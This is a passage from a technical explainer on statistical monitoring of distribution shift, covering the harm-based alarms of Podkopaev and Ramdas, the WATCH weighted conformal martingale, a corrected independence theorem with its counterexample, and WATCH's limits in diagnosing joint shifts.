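Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that users should get an alarm only when a shift does real harm. The user chooses a measure of harm, such as the rate at which prediction sets miss the answer, and a tolerance, such as five percentage points. From labelled source data, the method computes an upper limit for the old miss rate. As labels arrive from the target, it updates a lower limit for the new miss rate, using a bound that holds at all times at once. It raises an alarm when

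lower limit on the target > upper limit on the source + tolerance.

If each limit fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The shift can take any form, and the target can keep changing. The method requires labels, but they can arrive late.

One test used prediction sets with a 90% coverage target for small photographs, some with artificial fog. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm. Another test measured classification accuracy on handwritten digits. The most harmful distortion was shifting the digit in a random direction, which arguably looks the mildest to a person. So neither a person's impression nor a test on the inputs reliably shows how harmful a change is.

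When the target keeps changing, the method tracks the average miss rate since monitoring began, so a good start can delay an alarm. If coverage is 90% for the first 1,000 cases and then falls to 80%, the average miss rate doesn't exceed 15% until another 1,000 cases have passed. The user can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step, but the computing time then grows with the square of the number of cases. A false alarm also becomes inevitable eventually, although the user can make the average wait for one long.

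### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines betting with weighted conformal prediction. Its monitor is meant to adapt to input shifts that reweighting can correct, raise an alarm for other shifts, and indicate the cause.

The main change is that the p-value uses the same weights as weighted conformal prediction. It equals

weight of cases with higher scores + U × weight of cases with equal scores,

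where U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the new case counts among those with equal scores. If P(Y | X) is unchanged and the weights are right, the p-value is uniform. A long winning streak is therefore evidence that either the relation has changed or the weights are wrong.

The table shows the effect of the weights in the two-group example after B's share grows to 80%. It gives the approximate number of labelled cases before the money reaches 100, assuming a large calibration sample and constant bets on small p-values.

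| Group B's errors | No weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (relation unchanged) | 49 | the money doesn't grow |
| 0 to 4 | 23 | 40 |

WATCH runs two monitors in parallel. One uses only the inputs, and bets on how far each new input lies from its nearest neighbours. The other uses labels and starts without weights. When the input monitor passes a set level, WATCH begins to estimate the density ratio with a classifier, updates it as cases arrive, and uses the weights in both the p-values and the prediction sets. The two monitors together give a diagnosis:

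| Input monitor | Label monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, corrected by the weights |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

If a new case has so much weight that its prediction set contains every answer, WATCH lowers the case's p-value. Otherwise, such sets could hide a serious lack of overlap.

Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, by making younger and better-educated people more common after the 500th case. Without weights, coverage rose above 90%. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed its intervals and raised none.

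They then changed the answers in three datasets and measured the average number of cases before an alarm. Every method in the table had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last column gives results for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, applied with no tolerance to the coverage of weighted prediction sets.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Tracking coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
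| MEPS | 115.8 | 114.8 | 536.6 |
| Bike rentals | 190.0 | 192.4 | 602.5 |
| Superconductors | 173.2 | 169.7 | 802.9 |

WATCH detected the change three to five times as fast as tracking coverage did. The ordinary martingale was just as fast, so the weights don't explain the speed. A more likely reason is that the bets use the whole score, while tracking coverage uses only whether each case was covered. The drawback is that the bets can also win when scores change without any loss of coverage.

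WATCH's advantage was smaller when Prinster and colleagues allowed occasional false alarms, about one in 20,000 cases. WATCH then took 102.1 cases to detect the change on MEPS, compared with 111.3 for tracking coverage. On superconductors, it took 142.8 cases, compared with 192.9. On bike rentals, tracking coverage needed slightly fewer cases, 154.3 compared with 155.6. But it needed far more computing time.

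### The correction to the theorem

The limit on false alarms requires p-values that are independent as well as uniform. The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data if the weights are correct. The fifth version shows that this is false and adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which says that each new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The authors found the mistake while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory.

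The counterexample has three cases, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they differ, the third case equals the second. If they are equal, the third is another fair toss. Each p-value on its own is uniform, but the second carries information about the order of the first two cases, which helps to predict the third. When the second p-value is below 1/2, the third is below 1/3 with probability 11/24 instead of 1/3. A bettor who knows this can expect to gain 8.3% on the third case even though nothing has shifted, so the game isn't fair and the 1% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

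Independent cases meet the new condition, so the correction doesn't affect the use of WATCH for covariate shift, but that use has another gap. To save time, WATCH stops adding cases to the calibration sample once it starts using weights. All later p-values then depend on the same sample, so they aren't independent. The theorem covers them only if the user draws a new calibration sample for each case, or if the sample is so large that its scores match the source distribution exactly.

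Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the monitor as also testing whether the calibration sample is large enough. A long enough run can therefore end in an alarm when nothing has shifted. With 1,000 calibration cases and no weights, for example, true coverage typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point, and the monitor can eventually accumulate enough evidence of that difference to raise an alarm. Errors in the estimated density ratio can have the same effect.

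### When both kinds of change occur together

WATCH has no separate diagnosis for a joint shift. If the inputs change, the input monitor raises an alarm. If the relation changes too, the weights can't correct for it, so the label monitor also raises an alarm, and WATCH reports an extreme covariate shift. This follows from the decision rule, but Prinster and colleagues don't discuss it. Their examples and experiments change either the inputs or the relation, but not both, and they mention a more detailed diagnosis only as future work.

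The hospital that adopts a better drug and admits much older patients in the same winter would have its joint shift mistaken for an extreme covariate shift. The mistake matters because the two shifts need different remedies. After an extreme covariate shift, the hospital mainly needs outcomes for unfamiliar patients, because the old labels are still correct for familiar ones. A joint shift may make the old labels misleading for familiar patients as well.

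A poorly estimated density ratio can also make a mild shift look extreme. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, weights from logistic regression led to an alarm, while weights from a neural network corrected the same shift. If the input monitor is too insensitive to detect a change in the inputs, WATCH can report a concept shift even though the relation hasn't changed.

The effective sample size can help distinguish a joint shift from an extreme covariate shift. In the shift to 80% B, it is 31% of the calibration sample, so the source has plenty of relevant cases. If the label monitor still raises an alarm, the cause is probably a changed relation or a badly estimated ratio rather than a lack of overlap. With only two groups, the user can rule out a bad estimate by counting the cases in each group. With continuous inputs, the theorem of Lee and colleagues applies again, and the user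 has to assume that the relation is reasonably smooth.
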